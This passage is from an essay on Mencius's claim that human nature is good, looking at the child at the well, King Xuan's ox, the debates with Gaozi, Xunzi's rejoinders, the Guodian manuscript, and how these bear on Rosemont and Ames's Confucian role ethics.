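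In the translation on Kris Yotam's wiki, the last motive is that the onlooker might dislike a bad reputation, rather than the child's cries. All three motives would then be social. The example would target even more directly people who explain compassion by social advantage, but it would be a weaker reply to Yang Zhu, because Mencius would not have considered whether the onlooker was only sparing himself some discomfort. "Cries" seems the better translation, if only because worrying about a bad reputation is much the same as wanting fame among one's neighbours, which is already one of the motives.

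Mencius relies on his readers to imagine the child at the well and notice what they feel, rather than reporting how he has seen people react. Allinson (1992) writes that the example does not so much prove the original goodness of human nature as "mirror and activate" it. A reader who feels a twinge for the imaginary child has supplied the evidence himself. But this works only on readers who feel the twinge, and they can't be sure that everybody else does. Mencius says that anyone who lacked compassion would not be human, which seems to rule out exceptions by definition. His comparison with the four limbs is more helpful, because we still say that people have four limbs when we meet someone who has lost a leg.

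### Feeling alarm and doing something about it

Mencius never says that the onlooker saves the child. One of the commenters on Robins's post finds this significant, because a benevolent person would run over and grab the child, while someone who is merely alarmed has only the beginning of benevolence. Angle thinks this makes too much of what Mencius leaves out, since in his other examples the feeling does lead to action. Lai (2008), in *Of One Mind or Two*, also thinks the onlooker would naturally feel an urge to run and save the child, and compares the scene with the case of the drowning sister-in-law. The comparison is useful because a rule of ritual could make the man hesitate to rescue her, however strongly he feels the urge.

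Even if the onlooker pulls the child back, we learn little from one rescue about what he is like the rest of the time. He may still cheat his tenants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the inborn tendencies to virtue as sporadic and inconsistent, and gives the example of someone who would disdain to be addressed rudely but will act against his convictions for a large enough bribe. Mencius also chose a case in which it is easy to care, since the danger is sudden and obvious, the victim is small and innocent, and he mentions nothing that the onlooker would lose by caring.

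Mencius's argument also moves from the feeling of compassion to a heart that is supposed to produce it. Robins observes that nobody feels compassion all day long, yet Mencius says that everyone *has* a heart of compassion. This heart must therefore be something like a disposition or an ability, which produces the feeling when the occasion is right. The well example is evidence of such a disposition, but not of a reliable virtue. It is still enough to counter the view that people by nature care only about themselves, because purely selfish people would not be alarmed even for a moment.

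### The king and the ox

In a long conversation with King Xuan of Qi (1A7), Mencius shows how the disposition might become a virtue. The king asks whether a man like him could protect his people. Mencius says yes, because of a story he has heard from a courtier. The king was sitting in his hall when somebody led past an ox to be slaughtered for its blood, which the ritual for a new bell required. The king told them to spare it because he could not bear its look of fear, like that of an innocent man going to his execution. But he didn't want to give up the ritual, so he told them to use a sheep instead.

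The king's subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius gives a kinder explanation, that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. The king is delighted to have his behaviour explained, because he had not understood it himself. Mencius then asks whether he would believe a man who claimed he could lift half a ton but not a feather. The king says no. Mencius asks why anyone should then believe that the king's kindness can reach an animal but not his own people, who suffer from his taxes and wars. He says the king is unwilling to help them, not unable. He compares helping them to helping an old man crack his joints, which anyone can do, rather than to carrying Mount Tai across the sea, which nobody can.

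Scholars call what Mencius wants from the king *extension*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses it in terms of two similar cases. The king already notices the ox's suffering, feels compassion and acts, but he does none of these things for his subjects. He extends his compassion when he sees that the cases are alike in the way that matters, comes to feel for his subjects what he felt for the ox, and changes his policies. Mencius also recommends extension to people who aren't kings. They should treat the elderly in their own families as the elderly ought to be treated, and then do the same for the elderly in other families.

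It is harder to say what goes on in the king's mind when he does this. The blog post *Analogical Reasoning* considers whether he makes an ordinary inference: he ought to feel compassion for anything that suffers in a certain way, his subjects suffer in that way, and so he ought to feel compassion for them. But if Mencius were only asking the king to be consistent, the king could comply by withholding compassion from the ox, as he already had from the sheep. A commenter points out that Mencian extension only carries concern outwards, from the near case to the distant one, and a demand for consistency can't explain why. A person can also accept that he ought to feel something without feeling it.

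Another commenter summarises a different view from the philosopher Philip Ivanhoe, who compares the king to someone learning to recognise a chord. Mencius gets him to recall how his compassion felt and to tell it apart from his other feelings, so that he can pick it out again when his desires for conquest, sex and wealth are drowning it out. This reading fits the conversation better, because Mencius spends a long time on what the king felt about the ox and doesn't state a general principle about suffering. The feather, though, does seem to be part of an argument. Someone who can use a power to do a hard thing can use it to do an easier one, so the king *can* care for his people, whether or not he yet does.

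This argument is not very good, because it isn't obvious that caring for one's subjects is easier. By Mencius's own account, the king pitied the ox and not the sheep because the ox was in front of him, and most of his subjects are out of sight, as the sheep was. Robins rather wishes that Mencius had told the king to tour the country, where he would feel his people's hardships more vividly, and that would have been sensible advice. Instead Mencius remarks that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen, since he couldn't bear to eat an animal whose cries he had heard.

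The remark about the kitchen has troubled many readers. Robins takes it to mean that the king's compassion for the ox was out of place, while others on the same blog think Mencius is only describing how a good person feels. Either way, Mencius doesn't ask the king to abolish the sacrifice. He doesn't want people to extend compassion to everything that suffers or to act on it whenever they feel it. If people can't tell from the feeling alone where to direct it, they need other guidance, and ritual and roles are obvious candidates.

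### Reflection

Mencius calls part of this guidance *si*, translated as "reflection". In 6A15 he contrasts the heart with the eyes and ears. Things pull the eyes and ears along, and these organs can't consider whether to follow. The heart can, and it gets what it is looking for if it reflects, but not otherwise.

Mencius seems to mean something closer to paying attention than to working out a proof. In 6A9 he imagines two people learning the board game go from the best player in the land. One listens, while the other thinks about a bird that may be flying over and how he would shoot it. The second will not play as well, and this isn't because he is less intelligent. Unlike skill at go, compassion grows from a sprout that people are born with, but Mencius thinks it too will come to little in someone who is always distracted.

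Often another person has to prompt the reflection. An official asked Mencius (3B8) whether he could lighten a heavy tax a little this year and deal with the rest next year. Mencius told him about a man who stole one of his neighbour's chickens every day. When somebody objected, the man offered to cut down to one chicken a month and stop the following year. The official presumably already disapproved of stealing chickens, and Mencius only had to get him to see the tax in the same way. So a teacher can prompt someone to reflect, but relies on a response that the pupil already has.

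### Barley and Ox Mountain

If everyone starts with the same four sprouts, Mencius has to explain why people turn out so differently. In 6A7 he observes that most young men behave well when harvests are good, and most turn violent when harvests fail. He thinks the cause is hunger trapping their hearts, not a difference in what Heaven gave them. He compares them to barley, which all ripens by the summer solstice if farmers sow the same seed in the same ground at the same time. If the yield is uneven, the cause is poorer soil, less rain or lazier farming.

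People also need certain conditions to grow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: food and safety, moral education, and their own effort. Mencius tells King Xuan that common people without a steady livelihood can't keep a steady heart, and that a ruler who lets hunger drive them to crime and then punishes them has set a trap for them. His remedy is to plant mulberry trees by every homestead, leave farmers alone in the growing season, and attend to the village schools. But the pupil who was dreaming of birds had a good teacher and presumably enough to eat, so what he lacked was effort, which barley doesn't need. The comparison with barley therefore explains why a whole village goes wrong in a famine better than it explains why one brother becomes a sage and the other does not.

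In 6A8, Mencius describes damage worse than a bad harvest. Ox Mountain, outside the capital of Qi, was once covered with beautiful trees, but people from the city cut them down. Rain and dew brought up new shoots, but cattle and sheep ate them. Now the mountain is bare, and people suppose it never had any trees. Mencius thinks we make the same mistake about a brutal man. His heart recovers a little during the night, so in the early morning his loves and hates are still somewhat like other people's. Then he undoes this recovery during the day. If he goes on long enough, the recovery at night no longer preserves what he started with, and people who see him conclude he never had it.

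If someone objects that he has met people who would watch the child fall and feel nothing, Mencius can reply, as with Ox Mountain, that such people have lost their compassion. But if he counts all kindness as evidence of the sprouts and explains all cruelty as damage to them, no adult's behaviour could count against the theory. The theory avoids being empty because the shoots on the mountain keep coming up as long as the damage is incomplete, so we should expect even rather bad people to have decent reactions when nothing gets in the way. King Xuan is a good example, since he wanted to conquer his neighbours but could not bear to watch an ox tremble.

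Mencius also thinks that a person's work can do some of the damage. In 2A7 he holds that a man who makes arrows is no less humane than a man who makes armour, but the arrow-maker worries that his arrows will fail to hurt people, while the armour-maker worries that people will get hurt. He concludes that one should be careful in choosing a trade. Rosemont and Ames could cite this passage because it shows a role shaping what a man cares about from day to day. But it also counts against them, since Mencius assumes that the two men were equally humane before they took up their trades, and that the arrow-maker already had a humane feeling that his trade could damage.

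### What it means to call human nature good

This requires Mencius to believe only that people can *become* good, as he told his disciple in 6A6, and not that they are good from the start. Many Chinese readers have learned a stronger version from the *Three Character Classic*, a primer that schoolchildren memorised for centuries, which opens with the claim that human nature is "fundamentally good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "fundamentally" comes from an interpretation popularised by Zhu Xi, not from Mencius. It suggests a goodness that is already complete underneath, which is close to what Mou Zongsan believed but fits poorly with Mencius's image of young barley, which still has to grow.

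However, "can become good" may be too weak a claim. Jones (2016), in *Correlative Reasoning about Water in Mengzi 6A2*, points out that people could have this capacity and be equally predisposed to become bad. Nearly everyone can learn to cheat at cards, but we don't conclude that human nature is dishonest. Jones finds an explicit claim that people *incline* towards goodness only in 6A2, where Mencius compares human nature to water running downhill.

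Kwong-loi Shun, whose *Mencius and Early Chinese Thought* (1997) the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes with approval, interprets Mencius as holding that people can become good because they have "emotional predispositions that already point in the direction of goodness". A block of marble has the capacity to become a statue of a saint but no tendency to, whereas compassion already inclines a person to do some of what a benevolent person would do. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry, by Shun and Van Norden, concludes that people should nourish their predispositions and not try to reshape them.

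This doesn't refute Jones's point, since people also have inborn appetites that often lead them astray, as Mencius admits in 6A15. But he does not think that appetites aim at anything bad. When King Xuan confesses that he is too fond of wealth and sex (1B5), Mencius tells him that this is no obstacle, so long as he lets his people have full granaries and marriages of their own. On this view, people do wrong when they follow their appetites and forget their compassion. Mencius does not list any bad sprouts, such as a delight in cruelty that grows into wickedness, alongside the four good ones. Shun's formulation fits Mencius's view well, but it is true of human beings only if he was right to leave such sprouts out.

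### An argument against Rosemont and Ames

Mencius never heard of the role-constitution thesis and did not argue against it. But his example can be turned into an argument that it is false:

1. If a person consists entirely of roles, then no moral feature of a person is prior to roles.
2. Anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion.
3. People would feel this because they have a disposition to compassion, and this disposition is a moral feature of a person.
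4. The disposition is prior to roles, in the sense that people do not get it from their roles and would have it without them.
5. So at least one moral feature of a person is prior to roles.
6. So a person does not consist entirely of roles.

The conclusion follows from the first four steps, so anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to deny at least one of them.

Ames has a reason to deny step 1. According to Hu, Ames holds that the heart-mind contains an "ethical sensorium", which includes the four sprouts, and that these grow into virtues only during a particular human life, through a collaboration between the person and the world. Ames could therefore say that compassion is present at the beginning, and is even moral in a way, but that a person develops *from* it and does not consist of it, even in part. This agrees with his and Rosemont's description of the sprouts as the initial conditions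 of a life in a family.

Step 2 is a claim about everyone, and a defender of the role thesis might doubt it. Mencius would have to reply with the Ox Mountain analogy. But the argument could still succeed if step 2 had a few exceptions, because the role thesis is supposed to be true of all persons, and a single person with a moral feature prior to roles would refute it.

Tang Junyi's reading suggests a way to deny step 3. If the alarm is only a passive disturbance, a defender might call it the raw material of morality and keep the word "moral" for what people do once they have learned how to respond. Or the defender could grant that compassion is moral but say it belongs to the human organism, as hunger does, and not to the person.

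That leaves step 4. The onlooker at the well is presumably an adult, who has been somebody's child and may be somebody's parent. Mencius shows that he isn't *trying* to please the neighbours, but neighbours and parents may still have helped make him the sort of man who feels alarm. An experienced driver brakes before she has time to think, but she had to learn to do it. A defender of the role view could also point out that compassion is the most favourable case for Mencius. Deference is always to someone, such as an elder or a guest, so it is harder to imagine in a person who has never stood in any such relation.

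A defender who denies step 1 can accept everything Mencius says about the well and disagree only about what a person is. If the defender denies step 4 instead, they have to explain how social life could produce the alarm, even in a stranger with nothing to gain.

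## The case that goodness is made rather than grown

Gaozi, who debated human nature with Mencius, and Xunzi, who attacked Mencius's view some decades later, both thought that people make goodness out of something that is not yet good, much as a craftsman makes a bowl out of wood. Their view supports explaining the onlooker's alarm at the well as a product of social life. If they were right, Mencius mistook something people had made for part of their nature.

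None of Gaozi's writings survive. We know his views mainly from the *Mencius*, whose compilers sided with Mencius. Mencius has the last word in each of the three exchanges that open Book 6, but scholars disagree about whether he wins any of them. Chong (2007) goes through them step by step in *Debating Human Nature* and concludes that he wins none.

### The willow and the cups

In 6A1 (Chinese Text Project, *Gaozi I*), Gaozi compares human nature to a willow, and making people benevolent and righteous to making cups and bowls from it. Mencius asks whether a craftsman can make them while following the willow's nature, or whether he has to injure the tree. If he has to injure it, then on Gaozi's view we must also injure people to make them good. Mencius adds that talk like Gaozi's will lead everyone to think of benevolence and righteousness as a disaster.

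Chong points out that Gaozi could simply agree that making people good may take some force, and say that how much it hurts depends on how pliable they are. One could reply for Mencius that the craftsman has to kill the tree, or that a pliable person can still suffer terribly. But Kwong-loi Shun notes that the two men are also comparing different things. Gaozi compares human nature to the willow as a material, while Mencius compares it to the willow's *nature*, which is to grow into a mature tree. Carving goes against the wood only if the wood was already becoming something else, and Gaozi denies that it was.

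Mencius's last remark is about what would happen if people believed Gaozi, which has no bearing on whether Gaozi is right. But his worry was understandable, because Yang Zhu's argument for living "for oneself" relied on the premise that Confucian duties injure the nature Heaven gave us, and the willow comparison seems to imply that they do. A Confucian who accepted the comparison would have to explain why anyone should agree to be injured in this way.

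The translator D. C. Lau offers another argument in Mencius's favour. To say that morality does violence to people is to say that there is something bad about it, which is itself a moral judgement. Lau concludes that Gaozi cannot avoid making moral judgements, and that they are therefore not artificial. Chong answers that someone can make moral judgements every day and still have a theory about where they come from. This seems right, since a linguist can use grammar while believing that people invented it.

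Law (2024), in *Mengziʼs Reception of Two All-Out Externality Statements on Yì 義*, uses the willow to work out what Gaozi means in a later dispute, in 6A4, when he calls righteousness "external".

### Whirling water

Gaozi then tries a different comparison (6A2), perhaps because water can't be injured. Human nature, he says, is like water whirling in a pool, which flows east or west depending on where you open a channel. Mencius grants this but asks whether water flows up as readily as down. He says human nature tends towards good as water tends to flow downwards. You can force water upwards by splashing it over your head, or by damming it and driving it uphill, and he thinks something similar has happened to people when they become bad.

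Some scholars think this clever reply decides the matter. Sarah Allan believes that Mencius won because he understood water better than Gaozi did. Jones disagrees because water follows the path of least resistance, which is not always downhill. It rises by itself in artesian wells, and floods carry it up over river banks, as anyone in ancient China would have known. Even if all water ran downhill, nothing would follow about people. Jones notes that one could just as well associate goodness with going up, as English speakers do when they say that someone who is getting worse is going downhill. The same comparison would then suggest that people are naturally bad. So Mencius may have shown that Gaozi's comparison does not prove human nature neutral, but his own comparison only illustrates his view.

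Mencius's comparison of human nature to water in 6A2 makes his belief clearer. As Jones explains it, a teacher who wants people to be good only has to remove obstacles, while one who wants them to be bad must also push them off course. If Mencius is right, raising a kind child should take less work than raising a cruel one. He gives no evidence for this there, so he has to rely on his examples of the child at the well and the king's ox.

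Some of Mencius's contemporaries thought history was evidence against him. In 6A6, a disciple reports their view that people loved goodness under the good kings Wen and Wu, and violence under the cruel kings You and Li. This is what we should expect if rulers shape what people love. Mencius could reply that the cruel kings forced people against their nature, but his opponents could say the same of the good kings.

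### "What is inborn is *xing*"

In 6A3 Gaozi says that what is inborn is what we call *xing*. Mencius attacks this definition with a series of questions. He first asks whether Gaozi means it in the way that we call white things white, and Gaozi says yes. He then asks whether the whiteness of a white feather is the same as that of snow, and the whiteness of snow the same as that of jade. Gaozi says yes again. Finally, Mencius asks whether a dog's nature is the same as an ox's, and an ox's the same as a human being's. The chapter ends without an answer.

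Lau and A. C. Graham thought this question refuted Gaozi. Chong thinks Gaozi could have said yes. In the next chapter Gaozi says that the appetites for food and sex are nature, and oxen have those too. He can still believe that people differ from oxen, because only people can shape their appetites into benevolence and righteousness.

Gaozi could also have given a better answer by taking back his first yes. He was wrong to agree that nature is like whiteness, which is the same wherever we find it. Everyone's birthday is the day they were born, but people have different birthdays. In the same way, "what is inborn" can define nature for every kind of animal even though dogs and human beings are born with different traits.

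Chan, in *Philosophical Thought of Mencius*, judges these replies by the rules for analogies developed by Mozi's followers, under which a debater succeeds by exposing an inconsistency in his opponent's position. By that standard, 6A3 is Mencius's best reply, at least if Gaozi wanted to distinguish human nature from the nature of oxen. But it doesn't refute the idea that nature is whatever we are born with, and Xunzi later built his whole case on that idea.

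### Xunzi's crooked wood

Xunzi was born around 310 BCE and became the most respected teacher of his day. In what is now chapter 23 of the *Xunzi*, he argues against Mencius, repeating that human nature is bad and that goodness comes from *wei*, or deliberate effort, also translated as "artifice" or "human product". The word for "bad" is closer to "detestable" than to "evil", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*. Xunzi thinks people fight because they know no better way to get what they want, not because they enjoy being wicked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* describes this as moral blindness.

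Xunzi begins with three things that people have from birth, as Patricia Ebrey translates him in Columbia University's *Selections From Xunzi*. They love profit, and if they follow this love they snatch things from each other and stop giving way. They feel hatred, and if they follow it they become violent and stop keeping faith. They desire pleasing sights and sounds, and if they indulge these desires they fall into sexual disorder and lose their ritual and moral principles. He concludes that people need teachers and ritual, as warped wood needs steam and force to straighten it and a dull blade needs a whetstone.

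Each step has an "if" in it, so some scholars have concluded that Xunzi thinks our desires are bad only in their results. Li argues in *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness* that Xunzi also thinks people have a natural *tendency* to act on their desires without restraint. To illustrate the difference, Li compares a violent criminal with an ordinary person who has wrongfully killed someone. The result is equally bad, but only the criminal is inclined to do such things. Li's best evidence is Xunzi's remark that a warped board needs the press frame, a device for straightening wood, whereas a straight board does not. Gaozi's willow had no bend in it, so here Xunzi is more pessimistic than Gaozi.

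Xunzi also gives examples from family life. A hungry man sees food but lets an elder eat first. A tired man does not dare to rest, because he is working on behalf of his father or elder brother. Xunzi says that such people act against their natural feelings, and that we call them good for it. The examples are well chosen, because deference is one of Mencius's four sprouts and here it plainly goes against appetite. But the hungry man may have more than one natural feeling. He could want the food and also feel some respect for the old man, and good manners would then help him act on one natural feeling over another. Chapter 23 also never mentions the child at the well, which is a harder case for Xunzi because the onlooker who feels alarm is not holding anything back.

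Some of Xunzi's other arguments are weaker. He claims that people want to be good because they are not good, on the principle that we want what we lack. But rich people often want more money, so the principle is doubtful. And if everyone does want to be good, Mencius could reply, as David Nivison has suggested, that this wish is the kind of thing he meant by a sprout. Xunzi also argues that if people were good by nature, the sages would not have needed to create ritual. This works against someone who thinks we are born virtuous, but Mencius thought we are born only with sprouts of virtue, which need cultivation.

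Xunzi's comparisons sometimes help Mencius too. Xunzi says the famous horses of antiquity could never have run a thousand *li* (several hundred kilometres) without the bit, the whip and a great driver. No doubt this is true, but the same driver could not have made a cow run that far, so the horses' natural ability mattered too.

Finally, Xunzi asks us to imagine removing the ruler's authority, the influence of ritual, the laws and the punishments, and then watching what happens. In Homer Dubs's translation, *The Nature of Man is Evil*, the strong would rob the weak and the many would tear the few apart in no time. Mencius's comparison of human nature to water would lead us to expect the opposite, that people without these restraints would tend toward good.

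This is a prediction rather than an observation, although anyone who had lived through the wars of the period could have found it believable. Mencius might accept it, since he thought that young men turn violent when harvests fail, and a country that has just lost its government soon has hungry and frightened people in it. But besides showing that people behave badly when order collapses, Xunzi must show that they have no natural inclination to behave well. Robberies can't show this, because some of the robbers may have felt sorry for their victims.

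Some scholars doubt that Xunzi wrote chapter 23, partly because of its style. If he didn't, we would mainly lose the slogan that human nature is bad. This would make little difference to the argument over roles, because in other chapters he also defines nature as what is so by birth and traces disorder to desires that nobody limits.

### How much of the quarrel is about a word

Xunzi accuses Mencius of not knowing what human nature is. He says that nature is what Heaven supplies, which nobody can learn or work at, and that whatever people acquire by study and effort is *wei*. Mencius therefore can't use people's ability to learn goodness as evidence that their nature is good.

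If Graham's account of *xing* is right, this objection doesn't apply to Mencius. Mencius would be describing what human beings grow into, while Xunzi is describing what they have at birth, and both claims could be true. The two also agree that everyone can become good, that many people don't, and that it takes effort. Voo (2005), in *Mencius and Xunzi*, lists scholars who conclude that the dispute is largely verbal, including Lau, Graham and Nivison, who accuses Xunzi of "linguistic legislation". Voo sides with Shun, Chong and Bryan Van Norden, who think that a real disagreement remains.

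Tseng (2013), in *「性惡」即「本惡」*, goes further and denies that the two men define the word differently. On this reading, both mean what people have from birth, which Mencius takes to be the four feelings and Xunzi takes to be natural desires. Mencius's remark in 6A6 that nobody welds the virtues onto us from outside does sound more like a claim about birth than about healthy growth.

We can test whether Mencius and Xunzi disagree only about the meaning of *xing* by stating their dispute without the word. Mencius holds that people have feelings that incline them towards virtue before anyone has taught them, and Xunzi denies it, so at least part of their disagreement is not just about the word's meaning.

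Mencius and Xunzi differ less than their slogans suggest, however, because Xunzi does not think that people are born with only greed and envy. He accepts that they naturally grieve for their parents, but points out that they do so very unevenly. Li reports that Xunzi describes some people who have forgotten by evening a parent who died that morning, and others who would mourn forever if we let them. When the prince of Teng put on coarse clothes and wept, Mencius would have said that the rites helped him to express a feeling that already pointed the right way. Xunzi thinks the feeling is no guide to how long people should grieve, so ritual has to shorten endless grief as much as it has to prolong grief that ends too soon.

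They also disagree about what people can do now. Mencius told King Xuan that the king was unwilling, not unable, to care for his subjects. Xunzi thinks that anyone *could* become a sage but that not everyone is *able* to. *Xunzi and Mencius Meld*, a blog post, quotes Xunzi's passage and asks how his view differs from Mencius's, if Mencius also thought that people need training. One answer is that Xunzi's view changes what we can fairly say to the king. A woman with healthy hands could learn the violin, but if she has never held one, it would be unfair to call her unwilling to play tonight. If Xunzi is right, the king may be in her position and need training more than reproach.

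Those lessons would come from outside him. Mencius tells people to attend to a response they already have, while Xunzi tells them to find a teacher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Xunzi's student to a child who practises the piano because her parents buy her ice cream afterwards, and who years later may play for love of it. Xunzi thinks that people similarly take up ritual because it helps them get some of what they want, and that practice can eventually make them value it for itself. He calls this transforming one's nature. This is plausible for many virtues, but less so for the alarm at the well, because it is hard to think what reward would have taught people to feel it.

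### A manuscript from Guodian

Because Mencius's view prevailed, later readers assumed that his use of *xing* was the normal one and that Xunzi had twisted the word. This became less likely in 1993, when archaeologists found bamboo manuscripts in a tomb near Guodian, in Hubei province, including a text called *Xing zi ming chu*. Ivanhoe (2023), in *Nature Comes from the Mandate*, translates it in full and dates it with confidence to around 300 BCE, when the tomb was sealed. Mencius was then old or recently dead. Nobody knows who wrote the text, and it had disappeared by the early Han dynasty.

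Its author holds that all people have a nature but their hearts have no fixed intention. Joy, anger, grief and sorrow belong to this nature and appear when something outside draws them out. Middendorf (2008), in *Again on Qing*, translates another line as saying that what moves human nature "are things". The author compares this to bells and stone chimes, which make no sound until someone strikes them. Oxen grow large and geese spread their wings because of their natures, but human beings learn. Everyone within the Four Seas has the same nature, but people use their hearts differently because of what they have been taught.

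This is close to Xunzi's usage. Nature is what all members of a species have from birth, and instruction accounts for the differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Mencius's usage may have been the unusual one. That conclusion has to be tentative, because one text from one tomb can't show that most people shared its usage. Still, Gaozi's definition in 6A3 is of the same kind, so at least three writers or speakers used the word differently from Mencius.

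The author differs from Xunzi on other points. He says that benevolence comes in some respects from nature, and that of seven types of care, only the one that arises from nature is close to benevolence. He mentions people whose nature is good, apparently as an exceptional group. He also strongly dislikes *wei*, which Xunzi considers the source of all goodness, and says that everyone loathes people who practise it, though here the word must mean something like pretence. The manuscript is therefore good evidence that Xunzi did not invent his sense of *xing*, but it gives little reason to think Mencius was wrong about what human beings are like.

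The bells are a better image for roles than the willow. A bell needs someone to strike it, as a person may need parents and neighbours before any feeling appears. But a log only thuds when struck, so the sound also depends on what the bell is made of.

### Who made the first rituals?

Xunzi says that people become good through ritual and teachers, and that sage kings created ritual. He also says that the sages were born with the same bad nature as everyone else. He therefore needs to explain how the sages became good with no ritual or teachers to learn from.

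Xunzi's own answer is that a sage makes ritual as a potter makes pots, through skill and not from inborn nature. The Warring States Project pairs this passage with Gaozi's willow analogy, dates both to about 274 BCE, and suggests that the "Gaozi" of 6A1 is really Xunzi under another name, with Mencius's followers replying to him. But the potter analogy doesn't explain how the first sage acquired his skill, because potters learn from other potters and the first sage had no earlier sage to learn from.

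The historian Fung Yu-lan thought intelligence was enough to explain how morality began. People understood that they could not survive without an orderly society, or have one without morality, so the clever ones invented it. Li objects that people use intelligence to get what they want, and a clever, selfish man might want to exploit everyone else. The selfish New Yorkers in Rosemont's example were also intelligent, but that did not keep their streets clean.

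The Chinese scholar Wang Guowei, and later A. C. Graham, suggested that human nature, as Xunzi describes it, contains good desires as well as bad ones. The sages could then have built on the good ones, for instance by basing the mourning rites on natural grief. Wang concluded that Xunzi had contradicted himself, since he also claimed that human nature is bad. Li replies that the sages can't have worked out from natural grief how long mourning should last, since some people grieve for a day and others for life. This is a good reply to the idea that the rules came from feelings, but the sages may still have needed those feelings to care about having rules at all.

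A more recent suggestion is that Xunzi thought human nature was neutral, so nothing in it would have resisted the sages. Li rejects this because Xunzi compares human nature to a warped board. Even if the suggestion were right, it would do little to explain why anyone invented ritual, since not resisting ritual isn't a reason to invent it.

Li's own answer comes from chapter 19, where Xunzi explains that desires without limits lead to struggle, disorder and poverty, and that the ancient kings hated disorder. They disliked it as people dislike the heat of midsummer, not for moral reasons, and they made rules to get rid of it. Li imagines a crowd shoving around a well and spilling one another's water. One bright man, fed up with this, suggests that everyone line up in the order they arrived. The others see that they will get water sooner. A few strong men may prefer shoving, but they can't fight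 the whole crowd, so the first rule of ritual is established without anyone having to be good.

Li's story avoids the New York problem because everyone can see who is jumping a queue. It works less well for the rest of ritual. Mourning a parent for three years, eating gruel and wearing coarse clothes, does not help anyone get water sooner, so a man who merely hated pushing and shoving would have no reason to propose it. Li does allow that the sages worked partly from natural feelings. But grief for one's parents existed before ritual, and Mencius would ask why it does not count as the beginning of something good.

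The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts more weight on time. People may have developed ritual as they did pottery, by trying things over many generations and keeping what worked. Nivison suggests that different sages contributed different parts, one discovering fire, another farming, and another the respect that husbands and wives owe each other. This fits well with Li's account, in which people started because they disliked disorder. A long series of improvements then explains how they got from simple practices like queuing to rituals like funerals.

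Scholars disagree about whether the sages discovered the Way or invented it. Xunzi compares ritual to the markers that people set up at a ford to show where the water is deep. Taken literally, this means the sages found out where it was safe to cross rather than deciding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this reading and notes that Xunzi thinks ritual works because it follows distinctions human beings naturally make, such as that between old and young. An older entry in the same encyclopedia says instead that the sages invented the Way and that it needs no further improvement. If the sages discovered the Way, Xunzi comes closer to Mencius, because ritual then reflects something already in people. However, a natural tendency to notice who is old does not amount to a tendency to let that person eat first.

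### What Xunzi leaves under the roles

Rosemont and Ames could use much of Xunzi's account. If he is right, the argument from the child at the well fails, because whatever is moral in the onlooker's alarm came from teachers, ritual and other people. Xunzi also says that a man with good friends comes closer to humanity every day without noticing it, and that if you don't know a man, you should look at his friends.

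But Xunzi does not think that a man *is* his friends, or his roles. When he imagines removing ritual and government, he removes most of the guidance people have on how to be sons, ministers and neighbours, and he expects to find people still there, robbing each other. They are not good people, but they want things and know how to get them. The press frame likewise reshapes a board that already existed.

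The difficulty is greater with the sages. Whoever proposed the first queue was not filling a ritual role, since there were none. He disliked what he saw, thought of a remedy and talked the others into it. If a person consists entirely of roles, it is hard to say who did this. Rosemont and Ames can fairly answer that the sage kings are legends and that human beings have always been somebody's children. In their broad sense of "role", the people shoving at the well already had roles. Xunzi could not give this answer so easily, because he holds that a son who gives way to his father is acting against his nature and has learned to do so from ritual.

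Defenders of the role view might also say that Xunzi puts mostly appetite beneath the roles, and that this threatens their view no more than a baby's hunger does. That reply is reasonable for greed and envy but less convincing for the heart, which in Xunzi's account rules the body and takes orders from nothing. A desire leads to action only if the heart approves it, so a hungry man can wait while an elder eats.

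The untrained heart is admittedly a poor judge. Li argues that before ritual existed, it could only have approved whatever people desired, so Rosemont and Ames could treat it as one more thing that a person develops from. But Xunzi expects more of it. He thinks that a bad man usually has to take the first step towards reform himself, and that nobody can force him to, so the man decides to look for a teacher before he has the role of a student.

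## The case that human nature is itself an achievement

Xunzi thought that people become good by working against the nature they were born with. Ames thinks that, for Mencius, human nature is itself something people achieve. He argued this in a 1991 essay whose title asks whether Mencius's phrase *ren xing* means "human nature". Ames says that in human beings *xing* comes closer to "character", "personality" or "constitution" than to what we generally mean by nature (quoted in Pan, *A Picture of Human Composition*, 2005).

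Nobody is born with a finished character. So if *xing* ("human nature") means something like character, Mencius can call it good without implying that goodness comes before roles. People would make their nature good by living as sons, neighbours and friends, starting from the four sprouts. A role ethicist could then accept all of the *Mencius* and still hold that a person consists of roles.

### Human becomings

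In *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, Ames (2010) contrasts the Greek question of what a human being is with the Confucian question of how somebody becomes fully human. The most persistent Greek answer was a permanent, ready-made soul, while Confucians answered that people become fully human together, by cultivating their relations with family and community. Ames therefore prefers the term human "becomings".

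Ames takes much of this from Tang Junyi, the philosopher who read *duan* as a starting point. Tang held that the direction a creature's life is taking matters more to its *xing* than any list of its qualities. He also thought that a thing's *xing* includes what it does for other things. The nature of soil, for example, is partly to be porous and partly to keep plants alive. A person's nature would likewise include what she does with and for other people. Tang doubted that human beings have any fixed nature, because the world and what people hope for in it keep changing. Ames concludes that people start with, above all, a "propensity for growth, cultivation, and refinement".

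Suppose a small boy cries when his grandmother falls ill. On the more usual reading of Mencius, he has a little compassion inside him, which may grow until he is a benevolent man. Ames would begin with the boy and his grandmother together. She has fed him and sung to him, he has clung to her, and his tears are part of the relationship they have made. On his view, if the boy later becomes good at looking after people, he will owe it to many such relationships. In *Zoetology*, Ames (2023) rejects the idea that a person's potential is "front-loaded", or present from the start. He thinks it arises as people and their circumstances act on each other. This is clearly true of some potential. Nobody had the potential to be a concert pianist before there were pianos, although some people no doubt had long fingers and a good ear.

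Ames (2017), in *Recovering a Confucian Conception of Human Nature*, compares three models of human nature. On the "discovery" model, goodness is complete in everyone and we only have to uncover it, much as Mou Zongsan believed. On the "developmental" model, we are born with a tendency towards goodness that grows. Ames prefers a "narrative" model, on which a person and their world develop together. He accepts that everyone has "native beginnings", but describes these as the beginnings of family, community and other relationships. Harroff (2018), in *Resolute Agency in Confucian Role Ethics*, extends this approach to a line of Confucians that includes Mencius, and calls persons "role-encumbered becomings".

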